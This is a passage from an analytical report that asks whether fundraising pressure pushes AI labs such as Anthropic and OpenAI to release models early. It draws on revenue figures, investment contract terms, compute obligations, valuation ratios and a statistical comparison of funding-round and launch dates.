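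The round matters far more for the young company. If its run-rate revenue is $10 million and the new model would increase that by 50%, a three-month delay costs $1.25 million in sales. A 20% markdown costs its owners about 14 times as much.

Actual sales suggest which rows are realistic. Parekh reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third. If a delay had prevented all of that growth, the company would have taken in $5.2 billion less, close to the figure in the last row. But much of the growth must have come from existing models and new sales contracts, so the effect of one launch was probably well below that. The table also overstates what the owners lose because it counts sales rather than profit, and the lab needs computing power to serve the extra customers. However, it leaves out customers who go to a rival during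 the delay and don't return.

A hurried launch may not bring in the extra revenue. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, then grew more slowly. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers disliking Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If his main explanation is right, frequent launches did little for revenue when customers preferred a competitor's model. A lab that launches early by cutting the work that makes the model good could lose both the sales and the higher share price.

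The lab loses the same revenue whether or not it is raising money, so that loss alone can't show that funding rounds speed up releases. A lab owned by a large parent company would have just as much reason to launch to avoid it. Raising money before the model is ready adds the markdown, which the lab can avoid by delaying the round instead of releasing the model sooner.

### Payments that depend on an event

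A lab can't reschedule a payment so easily if a contract ties it to an event. Several of the largest AI investments include payments of this kind. None of the disclosed conditions involves releasing a model, but the companies have kept some important terms secret.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI is the largest. Amazon announced that it would pay $15 billion first and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". GeekWire examined the filings and found two events that oblige Amazon to pay the rest:

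- OpenAI files to list its shares. Amazon then has until four weeks after OpenAI notifies it, or five business days after the public filing, whichever is later.
- A "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs. Amazon then has five business days to pay, but the companies blacked out the definition of the event.

The second event may be the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level. PYMNTS's *Amazon’s $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI* relayed a report by The Information, published while the two sides were still negotiating, that the later money could depend on a listing or on AGI. The filings confirm only the listing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was no longer making deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign against an AGI clause, but his words don't exclude a payment that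 starts when OpenAI reaches AGI. Because the milestone is undisclosed, it could also concern a particular model.

Even so, the contract probably puts less pressure on OpenAI than its size suggests. Amazon may buy the remaining shares whenever it likes, and its obligation lasts until the end of 2028. The companies apparently fixed the share price in advance, since the filing gives the later payment as $34,999,999,447.98, the result of a share price that didn't divide evenly into $35 billion. By the autumn OpenAI's valuation had risen to $1.25 trillion, so Amazon had good reason to buy the shares without being forced to. OpenAI would need the triggers most if its value fell and Amazon became reluctant to buy.

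SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, set a different kind of condition a year earlier. In April 2025 it announced that it would invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, partly on behalf of other investors, but that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't finish its corporate restructuring by the end of the year. Half of the money therefore depended on legal work and the approval of state attorneys general, and releasing a new model would not have secured it. OpenAI finished the restructuring in October.

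Anthropic can't get Amazon's additional funding sooner by launching a model, because the money becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Amazon said in 2026 that it would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more "tied to certain commercial milestones", while Anthropic's announcement described the $20 billion only as a possible future investment. The contracts published with the S-1 filing are more specific. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity, with the quantities blacked out. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers that capacity.

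By the end of June, Amazon had invested $5 billion of the $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

Google's contract comes closest to the kind of pressure the claim describes. Anthropic told Bloomberg that Google would add $30 billion to its first $10 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, and Rijo found that Google can tie this money to revenue. Anthropic didn't disclose the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether it was likely to miss them. If a deadline were close and revenue slightly short, launching a model would be an obvious way to close the gap, especially since a burst of early use raises sales immediately. Anthropic could also cut prices or sign more customers for its existing models. EconoTimes describes a separate option for Google to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price. Any purchase would reduce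 the amount available under the linked financing agreement.

### Computing bills and the date of the next round

Labs reserve computing power years before they know how many customers they will have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in its amended filing of 10 November. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and Anthropic may have to pay for some of the capacity even if it doesn't use it.

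Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay its suppliers.

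At the third-quarter level of $16.8 billion, Anthropic's revenue over a year would be $67.2 billion, less than the $70.7 billion due even before it pays its staff. If revenue grew by 10% each quarter, it would total $85.8 billion over the year and leave $15.1 billion before staff pay. If a late model delayed all of that growth by one quarter, revenue would total $78 billion and leave $7.3 billion. Revenue would be 9% lower, but the money left over would fall by about half because the payments due are fixed.

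The bills get larger after the first 12 months. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, which works out to an average of about $117 billion a year after that first year. To cover that from sales alone, Anthropic would need revenue about 75% above its third-quarter pace.

Some suppliers let labs postpone the payments. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and, according to Rijo, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion over five years if Anthropic neither repaid it nor converted it into shares. The arrangement reduces Anthropic's immediate need for revenue but means it will need more later.

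OpenAI has made similar promises. GeekWire reports that in 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services, and that its 2026 deal with Amazon added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract. If the spending is spread evenly, Amazon's addition alone costs $12.5 billion a year, about half of OpenAI's annual revenue at its March 2026 rate. Amazon's promise to invest the later $35 billion also ends if the two companies' collaboration agreement ends.

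Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for this risk. EconoTimes reports that he told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic bases its commitments on a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, so it expects to do better about nine times in ten. If the forecast is sound, one late model shouldn't leave Anthropic unable to pay. Anthropic has signed many more contracts since then, but it had $131 billion on hand in June. According to Kahn, it has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending for several years, which would make its revenue less dependent on each launch.

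A lab with less cash is less able to wait for its next model before raising money. For example, a lab might have twelve months of runway and spend most of its money on computing contracts it can't cancel. If it wants six months of cash left when it starts talking to investors, so that it can refuse a poor offer, it has to start by the end of month six. A model due in month three can slip by three months without affecting the round. If the model is due in month six and runs late, the lab has to start the talks without it, wait while the cash runs down, or launch it before the work is finished.

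## What have investors paid for: new models, revenue or the team?

Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have paid mainly for fast-growing revenue, while investors in several newer labs have paid billions for founders who had released little or nothing. A new model helps a large lab raise money chiefly by bringing in sales, which take weeks or months to arrive. OpenAI's valuation kept rising in 2025 and early 2026 despite a disappointing launch and a strong model from Google. In autumn 2026 it had strong new models but still had to accept a lower price than it wanted.

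### Valuations compared with revenue

Dividing a lab's valuation by its run-rate revenue gives the number of years of current sales that investors paid for. In May 2026 Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and had a run rate of $47 billion, a ratio of about 21. The table gives the same ratio for earlier rounds, using post-money valuations. Anthropic's first run rate in the table is from the start of 2025, so the true ratio for March 2025 was somewhat lower. OpenAI's first two run rates come from press reports, and the third comes from finance chief Sarah Friar's statement that monthly revenue first reached $1 billion in July 2025.

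| Lab and date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $61.5 billion | about $1 billion | 62 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $157 billion | $3.6 billion | 44 |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $300 billion | $5.5 billion | 55 |
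| OpenAI, October 2025 (secondary sale) | $500 billion | $12 billion | 42 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |

Anthropic's ratio of valuation to revenue fell by two-thirds because its revenue grew about 47-fold while its valuation grew almost 16-fold. The high initial ratio makes sense if investors expected much of that growth. The $61.5 billion valuation in March 2025 was only 12 times the run rate Anthropic reported six months later. The September valuation was 13 times the run rate at the next round, and the February valuation was 8 times the run rate at the round after it.

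The same calculation for OpenAI gives 29, 25 and 21. Its investors therefore paid about twice as much for each dollar of revenue at the next deal. They may have hoped that OpenAI would later earn more from ChatGPT's huge audience, most of whom use it for free.

Revenue growth was more than enough to account for the rise in Anthropic's valuation between the February and May rounds. Its run rate rose 3.4-fold over those months, while its pre-money valuation in May was 2.4 times the February post-money figure. Anthropic also announced Mythos and released Claude Opus 4.7 between the rounds. Investors may have paid extra for Mythos, apart from any revenue it brought in, but if so, something else lowered the ratio of valuation to run rate by even more, such as an expectation that growth would slow.

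Better models also increase revenue, so the two explanations overlap, but they imply different launch dates. If investors pay for the new model itself, a lab can launch it as late as the day before they set the price. If they pay for sales, the lab has to launch early enough for customers to start using the model. Anthropic's formula counts usage over 28 days, so a model needs about four weeks on sale before its full effect shows up in the run rate. Claude Opus 4.8 came out on the day Anthropic announced its May round, so it can't have contributed to the $47 billion.

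A lab that expects investors to look mainly at revenue therefore has a reason to launch a month or two before a round. This pressure is harder to detect than pressure to launch in the final week, and it may be stronger, because a model released too late adds nothing to the revenue investors see.

### Disputes over how labs count revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI count some of their revenue differently, which affects any comparison between them. Both sell models through large cloud companies, which keep part of what customers pay. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $30, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the $30 as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). For some sales of this kind, OpenAI counts only the $70 it receives. Accountants call the $100 gross revenue and the $70 net revenue. Either way, the lab has $70 left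 for its other costs.

The choice depends on which company is the principal in the sale and which is an agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the test is who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal, so it reports gross revenue.

This became a public quarrel in April 2026, when Anthropic's stated run rate reached $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, claimed in an internal memo that the figure was about $8 billion too high. Gizmodo noted that the correction would cut Anthropic's run rate to $22 billion, behind OpenAI's of about $24 billion. According to the newsletter savvymonk, Dresser objected to how Anthropic counts sales through Amazon and Google, while OpenAI deducts Microsoft's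 share from its own sales through Microsoft's cloud.

For Dresser's $8 billion figure to be right, the cloud companies would have to keep 27% of everything Anthropic sold. If only half of Anthropic's sales went through them, they would have to keep 53% of those sales. That is a large cut, although they also supply computing power and may charge for more than finding customers.

Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* notes that private companies explain their revenue figures so poorly that rivals can easily attack them. It also doubts Dresser's claim that OpenAI's method is close to what a listed company would have to use.

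Reported growth rates also depend on the periods compared. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion and its growth at roughly 50% a quarter. OpenAI has said that its run rate grew by more than 70% in that quarter. These figures can both be true, because the first compares whole quarters and the second compares the last month of each. If monthly revenue rose steadily by a total of 70% between June and September, and the quarter's revenue was $10 billion, then September's revenue was about $3.9 billion. That is a run rate of $47 billion a year, compared with $40 billion if the quarter's revenue is multiplied by four.

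These choices can change which lab looks more expensive. OpenAI's autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion was 31 times its annualized revenue (third-quarter revenue times four), and Anthropic's listing at about $1.5 trillion was 22 times. But if OpenAI's method would still remove 27% of Anthropic's sales, Anthropic's ratio would be 30, almost the same as OpenAI's. This comparison is rough because the share of Anthropic's sales that goes through cloud companies has probably changed since April.

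Large investors see a lab's accounts before they invest, so a generous method of counting revenue shouldn't fool them. The method matters more for headlines, and for recruits and customers who compare the two companies by a single number. Investors find it harder to adjust for a jump in sales just after a launch, because they can't yet tell how much of it will last.

### Do valuations fall when a model disappoints?

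OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after more than a year of anticipation. Many users found it a smaller advance than they had expected, and some were so unhappy about losing an older model that OpenAI brought it back. Shortly before the launch, the press reported that OpenAI was discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $500 billion. The sale went through in October at that valuation.

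The next setback came in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3, which outscored OpenAI's best model on many widely used tests. OpenAI's following round, in March 2026, valued the company at $730 billion pre-money, 46% above the October figure. Neither setback led to a fall in OpenAI's share price that outsiders could see.

Even so, OpenAI might have sold shares at an even higher price if GPT-5 had impressed people or Google had been slower. Private valuations also hide bad news, because they change only when someone sells shares, and a lab can wait for its next good model before selling. OpenAI had four months after Gemini 3 came out to release improved models and sign up customers. Investors who wanted to bet on the news immediately had to trade the shares of other companies. Shares in SoftBank, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, fell by about 10% in one day that November as investors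 worried about competition from Gemini.

Anthropic's shares trade publicly, so their price offers a more direct test. Pejic reports that it rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to 1 December 2026. He attributes the rise to the shares' addition to a major stock index and to news that Anthropic's models might have broken some encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. If he is right about the second cause, investors do pay for evidence of ability before it brings in sales. But that evidence was a research result, which Anthropic could produce without releasing a new model to customers.

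### OpenAI's autumn 2026 round

OpenAI's attempt to raise money in autumn 2026 is the best-documented case of a large lab getting less than it asked for. In mid-September, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) relayed reports that investors had made the first offer, at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion, and that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. OpenAI cited growing demand for Codex, its coding tool, and its newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

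This is direct evidence that OpenAI expects new models to raise its valuation. The pressure to release models depends partly on such expectations, because a lab that believes investors want a launch will feel pressed to provide one even if those investors care more about something else.

Accounts of OpenAI's first asking price differ. According to most reports, it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but two investors told Reuters that it initially wanted $1.5 trillion. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Friar disputed the higher figure on television, saying it had started with a media report and never came from OpenAI.

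The round then shrank in several steps:

- **22 October:** After some investors objected to the price, OpenAI lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and asked for signatures by the end of the following week, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, describes.
- **30 October:** On the day of the deadline, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its target from $30 billion to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments.
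- **6 November:** OpenAI completed the first part of the round, worth about $11 billion. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* names SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX among the investors.
- **12 November:** CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).
- **1 December:** The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion in the first part and was struggling to find the rest. It had given investors more time to commit, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, explains.

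The round was therefore still open in early December 2026, with between $11 billion and $15 billion raised. The gap between the two totals may be money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

Reports also differ on whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), a news item by the hedge-fund site HedgeCo.Net, gives it as a post-money figure, citing the Financial Times. Ehsan reports that Friar confirmed it as pre-money, and Dina reports the same, citing CNBC. Friar is the more direct source. The difference is small, since OpenAI's shares cost about 47% more than in March if the figure is pre-money and about 44% more if it is post-money and OpenAI raises the full $20 billion.

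Reporters gave three main reasons for the trouble with OpenAI's funding round. The first was a fall in technology shares. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that by 30 October the Nasdaq index was 7.8% below its record of 6 October, and Alphabet's shares had fallen 12% in a day after it published its results. HedgeCo.Net adds that investors had begun to doubt whether the big cloud companies' spending on chips and data centres would pay off.

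The third reason was Anthropic's listing. OpenAI wanted to finish its round first because the two companies draw on similar investors. Anthropic then listed at $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion investors had expected, which made it harder for OpenAI to justify a similar valuation with less revenue and far larger losses. Faisal puts OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter at about $13.5 billion and Anthropic's at $567 million.

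The order of events suggests that these reasons explain the smaller round better than they explain the lower price. OpenAI cut the valuation on 22 October, four days before Anthropic's S-1 became public and a week before Alphabet's fall. By then the market had slipped somewhat from its record, but investors had valued OpenAI at about $1.2 trillion since September. The final price was only about 4% above their opening offer. They had probably allowed for OpenAI's new models in that offer, and few of them accepted the company's argument that the models justified another $300 billion.

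Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic gives a very rough idea of how much model quality mattered. Over the same autumn, Anthropic's expected valuation fell by 25%, while OpenAI's fell by 11% or 17%, depending on whether it first asked for $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion. Customers had been praising OpenAI's newest model and complaining about several of Anthropic's. If the falling market hurt both labs equally, Anthropic lost a further 8 to 14 percentage points for other reasons. Weaker models may explain that difference, but so may its slower revenue growth. The starting valuations were also only what the labs hoped for, and no buyer had agreed to them.

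It is also unclear how badly OpenAI needed the money. It presented the round to investors as an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock listing. It had raised $122 billion only months earlier, and in August and September it had paused some training for safety reasons. But The Information reported that OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and at that rate $11 billion lasts about three months. One financial adviser also told the Financial Times that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, which suggests that OpenAI could not easily have done without the money.

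Pejic calls OpenAI's position a down-round trap. He argues that public investors would prefer Anthropic unless OpenAI sold its shares at a heavy discount, so a listing would probably value OpenAI well below $1.25 trillion. His main evidence is an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, close to double OpenAI's share. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes the Financial Times's more cautious view that it is too soon to say OpenAI has missed its chance to lead the industry.

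OpenAI has answered its critics mostly with figures about customers. It told the Financial Times that its revenue run rate from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying. It has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, they would be paying 36 times the revenue forecast for 2026 but only 12 times that for 2027, so the price depends heavily on whether they believe the forecast. A good new model would make the forecast more believable, and OpenAI will need investors to believe it until the company's listing, which it has postponed to the first half of 2027.

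### Labs that raised billions without a product

Some investors will fund a lab before it releases anything. Since 2024 they have put large sums into new labs led by well-known researchers, and most of those labs had released nothing when they raised the money.

| Lab | Money raised | Valuation | Released before the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion, September 2024 | $5 billion | nothing |
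| Safe Superintelligence | $2 billion, April 2025 | $32 billion | nothing |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion, July 2025 | $12 billion | nothing |
| Reflection AI | $2 billion, October 2025 | $8 billion | a tool that answers questions about a company's code |
| Humans& | $480 million, January 2026 | $4.5 billion | nothing |
| AMI Labs | $1 billion, March 2026 | $3.5 billion before the new money | nothing |

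Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, is the clearest evidence that a lab doesn't have to launch something before each round. Its founders announced that their first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that they had set up the company to avoid short-term commercial pressure. Its valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, though it still had no product at the end of 2025.

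AMI Labs, which Turing Award winner Yann LeCun co-founded after leaving Meta, is trying to build AI that uses video and other sensor data to learn how the physical world works. It raised its money while its chief executive was warning that commercial uses could take years. Humans&, whose founders include former Anthropic and xAI researchers, set out to make AI that helps people work together.

Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first product in October 2025, three months after its funding round. The product, Tinker, is a tool for researchers to adapt existing open models, not a flagship model of the lab's own. Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, promised in its October 2025 funding announcement to release a leading open model in 2026. Any pressure from investors on these labs came from what the founders had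 promised to deliver after the round.

Paying for a team can be reasonable because the possible reward is so large. If a lab will end up worth either $1 trillion or nothing, an investor who buys in at a $32 billion valuation breaks even on average with a 3.2% chance of success, ignoring later dilution and the years of waiting. A modest first product would hardly change investors' estimate of that chance, and a poor one might lower it, so a famous founder can have a good reason to launch nothing before the next round.

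A lab can raise only so much on reputation alone. Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion in its first two rounds, less than 3% of what OpenAI raised in March 2026 alone. None of the labs in the table had raised nearly enough to compete with the leaders on computing power. Few investors who can risk $1 billion on a team's reputation would risk $50 billion, so a team that wants to build the largest models will eventually have to show results.

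A lab valued for its team can lose some of that value when people leave. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in mid-2025. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta that October, and two more returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Such departures also hurt labs with paying customers, but those labs still have something to sell.

### Labs that gave up building frontier models

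Three start-ups with respected founders stopped competing to build leading AI models in 2024, and their cases show that a launch can do little for a lab without enough revenue. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 at a valuation of about $4 billion. On 7 March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which the company said came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with 40% of the training computation. Twelve days later Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's founders, and most of the staff followed. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, largely to license the technology. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was free, and after the departures the company turned to selling AI services to businesses.

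Adept, which was building AI that could operate office software, raised $350 million in March 2023. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and part of the team. Adept said that if it had kept building its own large models, it would have had to devote a great deal of attention to raising money. Adept is one of the few labs to have publicly blamed the funding cycle for a change of plan, and it stopped building such models rather than releasing one sooner.

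Unlike Inflection and Adept, Character.AI had a very popular product, with about 20 million users a month, but most of them paid nothing. In August 2024 Google hired back its two founders and some of its researchers, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its chatbots running and began to rely more on other companies' models, which spared it the cost of building its own, something it had struggled to finance.

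In all three cases, a large company paid for researchers whom investors would no longer fund on the scale they needed. The buyers seem to have valued the people more than the products. Google paid well over twice Character.AI's March 2023 valuation of $1 billion, even though Character.AI kept its product. Founders this good could fail to raise another round and still get a well-paid job at a bigger lab, so they had less reason to rush out an unfinished model than if they had faced bankruptcy.

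## Do launches and funding rounds coincide more often than chance would predict?

Of nine funding rounds since 2023, the two labs announced three within a week of a flagship release, where about two would be expected by chance. The clearest coincidence was on 28 May 2026, when Anthropic announced its $65 billion round, released Claude Opus 4.8 and promised all its customers a Mythos-class model within weeks. More of the rounds also came in the month after a launch than chance would predict, but there is little sign that the labs had brought those launches forward.

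Some details of the May launch fit the idea that Anthropic wanted something new to show. Opus 4.8 came 42 days after Opus 4.7, the shortest gap between Anthropic's flagships up to then. Anthropic called the new model "a modest but tangible improvement". Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) noted that it still lagged behind Mythos, and Nolan reported that Andon Labs, an outside tester, found it worse than Opus 4.7 on some business tasks.

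Other details fit less well. Anthropic named neither Opus 4.8 nor Mythos in its funding announcement. The investors had agreed on a price before the public could use the model, so the launch could have influenced them only if they had seen the model in private. Anthropic may have aimed the launch more at future shareholders, since Nolan reported that the company was already preparing to list its shares. Anthropic also published an alignment assessment and safety tests with the model, though these don't show whether the testers had as much time as they wanted.

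### The rounds and the launches around them

The table covers the main sales of new shares to groups of investors from 2023 to November 2026. It leaves out secondary sales and deals with a single company, such as Amazon's investments in Anthropic. A flagship is a new leading model that paying customers could use, which excludes small models, models only for coding and previews for selected users. The dates come from the labs' own announcements, except for the last two rounds. The date for the first part of OpenAI's autumn round comes from Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), and Anthropic's first day of trading comes from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

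| Lab and date of round | Last flagship before it | Next flagship after it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 23 May 2023 | Claude, 14 March (70 days) | Claude 2, 11 July (49 days) |
| OpenAI, 2 October 2024 | o1-preview, 12 September (20 days) | o1, 5 December (64 days) |
| Anthropic, 3 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February (7 days) | Claude 4, 22 May (80 days) |
| OpenAI, 31 March 2025 | GPT-4.5, 27 February (32 days) | o3, 16 April (16 days) |
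| Anthropic, 2 September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August (28 days) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September (27 days) |
| Anthropic, 12 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February (7 days) | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April (63 days) |
| OpenAI, 31 March 2026 | GPT-5.4, 5 March (26 days) | GPT-5.5, 23 April (23 days) |
| Anthropic, 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, same day | Mythos-class model, promised within weeks |
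| OpenAI, 6 November 2026 (first part) | not counted | not counted |
| Anthropic, 19 November 2026 (listing) | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November (10 days) | none by early December |

OpenAI's autumn round doesn't count towards the totals because it was still open in December and so has no closing date.

OpenAI's March 2026 round can be dated to when it closed or to when most of the money was announced. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026), OpenAI had already announced $110 billion of it in February. That announcement came on 27 February, six days before the launch of GPT-5.4, the model OpenAI highlighted when the round closed. Investors had therefore committed 90% of the money before the launch. Some of them may have tried GPT-5.4 in private, but its public launch can't have persuaded them to invest.

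### How many matches would chance produce?

Suppose a lab launches a flagship every T days on average, at random moments. The chance that a window of w days contains at least one launch is:

1 − e^(−w/T)

If a lab launches flagship models at random times, once every 45 days on average, the chance of a launch within a week either side of a funding round is 28%. That window lasts 15 days, counting the day of the round. For two weeks either side, or 29 days, the chance is 48%, so almost half the lab's rounds would have a launch that close even if nobody coordinated the dates.

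Launches used to be much rarer, so each period needs its own T. By the table's definition, OpenAI and Anthropic together released 11 flagships across 2023 and 2024, 10 in 2025 and five in the first five months of 2026. On average, each lab launched one about every 133 days in 2023 and 2024, every 73 days in 2025 and every 60 days in 2026. The calculation assumes a T of 45 days for Anthropic's listing in November 2026.

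| Period | Rounds | Expected within a week | Actual | Expected within two weeks | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| January–May 2026 | 3 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| November 2026 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 9 | 1.7 | 3 | 3.0 | 4 |

Chance would produce at least three matches within a week about 24% of the time, and at least four within two weeks about 35% of the time. Labs also space their launches more evenly than the formula assumes, which makes a match more likely. If the spacing were perfectly even, the expected totals would rise to 1.9 within a week and 3.7 within two weeks, and most of the excess would disappear.

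Nine rounds are too few to rule out a real effect. At least five would have had to fall within a week of a launch for the probability of that much overlap by chance to be below one in 20, the usual standard. If fundraising pressure had moved one or two launches by a few weeks, this count would probably not show it.

All the matches came from Anthropic, which announced three of its six funding rounds within a week of a flagship release. The number expected by chance was 1.2, and a result like this would occur by chance about one time in 10. OpenAI had no matches in three rounds. The difference between the two labs deserves little weight, because singling out one lab after seeing the results makes a coincidence seem less likely than it was.

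The evidence from single-company deals is mixed. Amazon's three investment announcements with Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 each came more than three weeks before or after a flagship release. But Microsoft and Nvidia announced their investment in Anthropic on 18 November 2025, six days before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and Google agreed to its April 2026 investment eight days after the release of Opus 4.7.

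### Rounds in the month after a launch

A launch can't help a lab raise a round that has already closed, so if funding rounds push labs to release models sooner, launches should come before rounds. Many should come about a month before, so that sales of the new model have time to show up in the run rate.

Seven of the nine rounds came on the same day as a flagship release or in the four weeks after one. This window also lasts 29 days, so the expected number is again 3.0. If launches were randomly timed, seven or more rounds would fall in the window by chance less than 1% of the time. If launches were evenly spaced, this would happen between 2% and 3% of the time.

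This is the strongest pattern in the dates, but it depends on which date is used for OpenAI's 2026 round and whether o1-preview counts as a launch. If the round dates from February, when investors committed most of the money, only six rounds coincide with a launch, and randomly timed launches would match at least that many between 4% and 11% of the time. OpenAI called o1-preview a preview, although all paying ChatGPT users could try it. If it is also excluded, five rounds remain, and randomly timed launches would match at least that many about one time in seven.

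The pattern would support the claim more strongly if the launches before rounds had followed the previous flagship more quickly than usual, which would suggest that labs had hurried them. The labs made 15 flagship releases between January 2025 and May 2026, and six of them were the last before a round. Those six came an average of 81 days after the lab's previous flagship, compared with 67 days for the other nine.

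Launches before rounds therefore came after slightly longer intervals than other launches. Of the six, only Opus 4.8, at 42 days, came clearly faster than average. This comparison can't detect a rush if a lab planned to take 100 days and finished in 80. But if labs regularly rushed models out before raising money, there should be some sign of it in these intervals, and there is none.

### Why rounds would follow launches without any hurry

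A lab can choose when to announce a round much more freely than when to finish a model, so it can make the two coincide more often without moving any launches. Suppose it launches flagships at random times, on average once every 60 days, and is willing to hold a signed round for up to three weeks to announce it with a launch. The announcement will then fall within a week of a launch if there is one in the week before signing, on the day itself or in the three weeks afterwards. There is a 38% chance of a launch in those 29 days, compared with a 22% chance of a coincidence if the lab announces the round as soon as it signs.

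A successful launch can also bring in investors. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) compared listed companies whose share prices rise most with AI use and those whose prices rise least. Around model releases by leading developers, the first group gained 1.7% more over five days. The difference fell to 0.9% after adjusting for other influences on share prices, and the evidence for that smaller figure is weaker. This suggests that launches make investors more optimistic about AI, although the study measured other companies' shares rather than stakes in the labs. A lab that starts raising money then will tend to announce a round some weeks later.

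The advantage fades quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. After allowing each new model four weeks to find customers, they found that the typical leading model lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue over the next 12 weeks and three-quarters over the next 20. Its sales in dollars fell much less because the market was growing fast. Still, a lab that compares itself with rivals will look best to investors in the first two or three months after a launch, so it has good reason to raise money then.

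The funding cycle could therefore still pressure a lab that is late with a model and short of cash, even if most labs schedule their rounds around their launches.

### Launches that follow a rival's

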